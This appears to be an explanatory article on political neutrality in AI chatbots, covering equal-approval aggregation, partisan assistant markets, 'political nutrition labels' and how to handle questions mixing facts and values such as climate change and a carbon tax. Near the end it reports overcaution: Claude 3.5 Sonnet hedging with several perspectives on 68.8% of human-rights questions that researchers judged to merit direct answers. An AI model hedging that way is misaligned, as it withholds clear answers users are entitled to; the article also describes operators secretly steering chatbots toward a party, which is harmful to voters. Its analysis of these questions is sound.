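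Public input can also let a majority impose its views. If 70% of a sample supports a tax, a simple vote would produce a chatbot that supports it too. Equal approval avoids this by giving both sides the same weight whatever their size, but someone has to decide which groups are large enough to count. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups.

The choice of which public to sample also matters. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which models gave different answers in Armenian than in Azerbaijani about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Representative samples from Armenia and Azerbaijan would presumably disagree in the same way, so better sampling within each country wouldn't produce an answer that both accept.

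A market of openly partisan systems would prevent one company's politics from reaching everyone. Users who want a conservative or socialist assistant could choose one, as they choose newspapers. Stray and colleagues accept that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy. They also cite conflict research in which mediators with open ties to one side were sometimes effective.

But a market leaves the groups in conflict, each with its own system, so the danger of a race remains. It also doesn't help people who can't choose their system, such as the tenants' union whose application goes through the city's grant agent. Stray adds that no designer can work out in advance a partisan answer to every controversy in every country, so even these products need a sensible default.

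Disclosure would make hidden instructions harder to use. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that shows a model's leanings on several dimensions, along with likely sources of bias such as its training data and the people who rated its answers. A voter could then see that a chatbot's operator had told it to favour one party.

Disclosure doesn't remove the bias, and noticing a bias didn't seem to protect the people who played mayor. A published system prompt also doesn't reveal a lean in the weights, such as GPT's apparent preference for Democrats. Independent tests could reveal such a lean, so disclosure is more useful when combined with them.

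### When the sides dispute a fact

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether human activity is warming the climate and whether the government should therefore tax carbon. Scientific evidence answers the first question, but the second also depends on values. Stray and colleagues limit their definition to questions like the second, and use a similar pair to explain the limit.

If a developer applied equal approval to the first question anyway, the formula could select a false answer. An answer that correctly names human activity as the main cause might win approval from 90% of the tax's supporters and 35% of its opponents. An answer that falsely calls the cause an open question might win 55% on both sides. Neither answer has higher approval on both sides, so the formula would select the second one because its approval is equal.

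In 2025 Stray argued that the most widely approved answer would usually be accurate too, because people would reject an answer that left out important evidence. That depends on both sides accepting the same evidence, and here they don't. Anthropic's paired test could have the same problem. Its grader looks for equally strong evidence in both responses, so a truthful model might score lower when asked to support each side of the climate question.

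A better answer would state that human activity is warming the climate, then explain the main doubts and why the evidence counts against them. On the tax, it would instead give the best case for each side and say where economists are uncertain about its effects. Stray takes a similar approach to belief in a flat Earth. He would include the best flat-Earth arguments for a user who believes them, in the hope that the user would find the arguments for a round Earth more convincing, but he would not mention them in every answer about the planet.

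Someone still has to decide which questions the evidence has settled. Under Anthropic's standard, Claude should give several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", so the sides could argue about whether a consensus exists and whose opinion counts. Developers can also be too cautious. In tests by Fisher and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several perspectives on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, which the researchers thought should get a direct answer.

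Separating facts from values would help parties that accept the climate evidence but disagree about the tax, since the system could present each side's case fairly. A party whose programme depends on denying the evidence would still have a reason to fight over the system, because no accurate answer would satisfy it.
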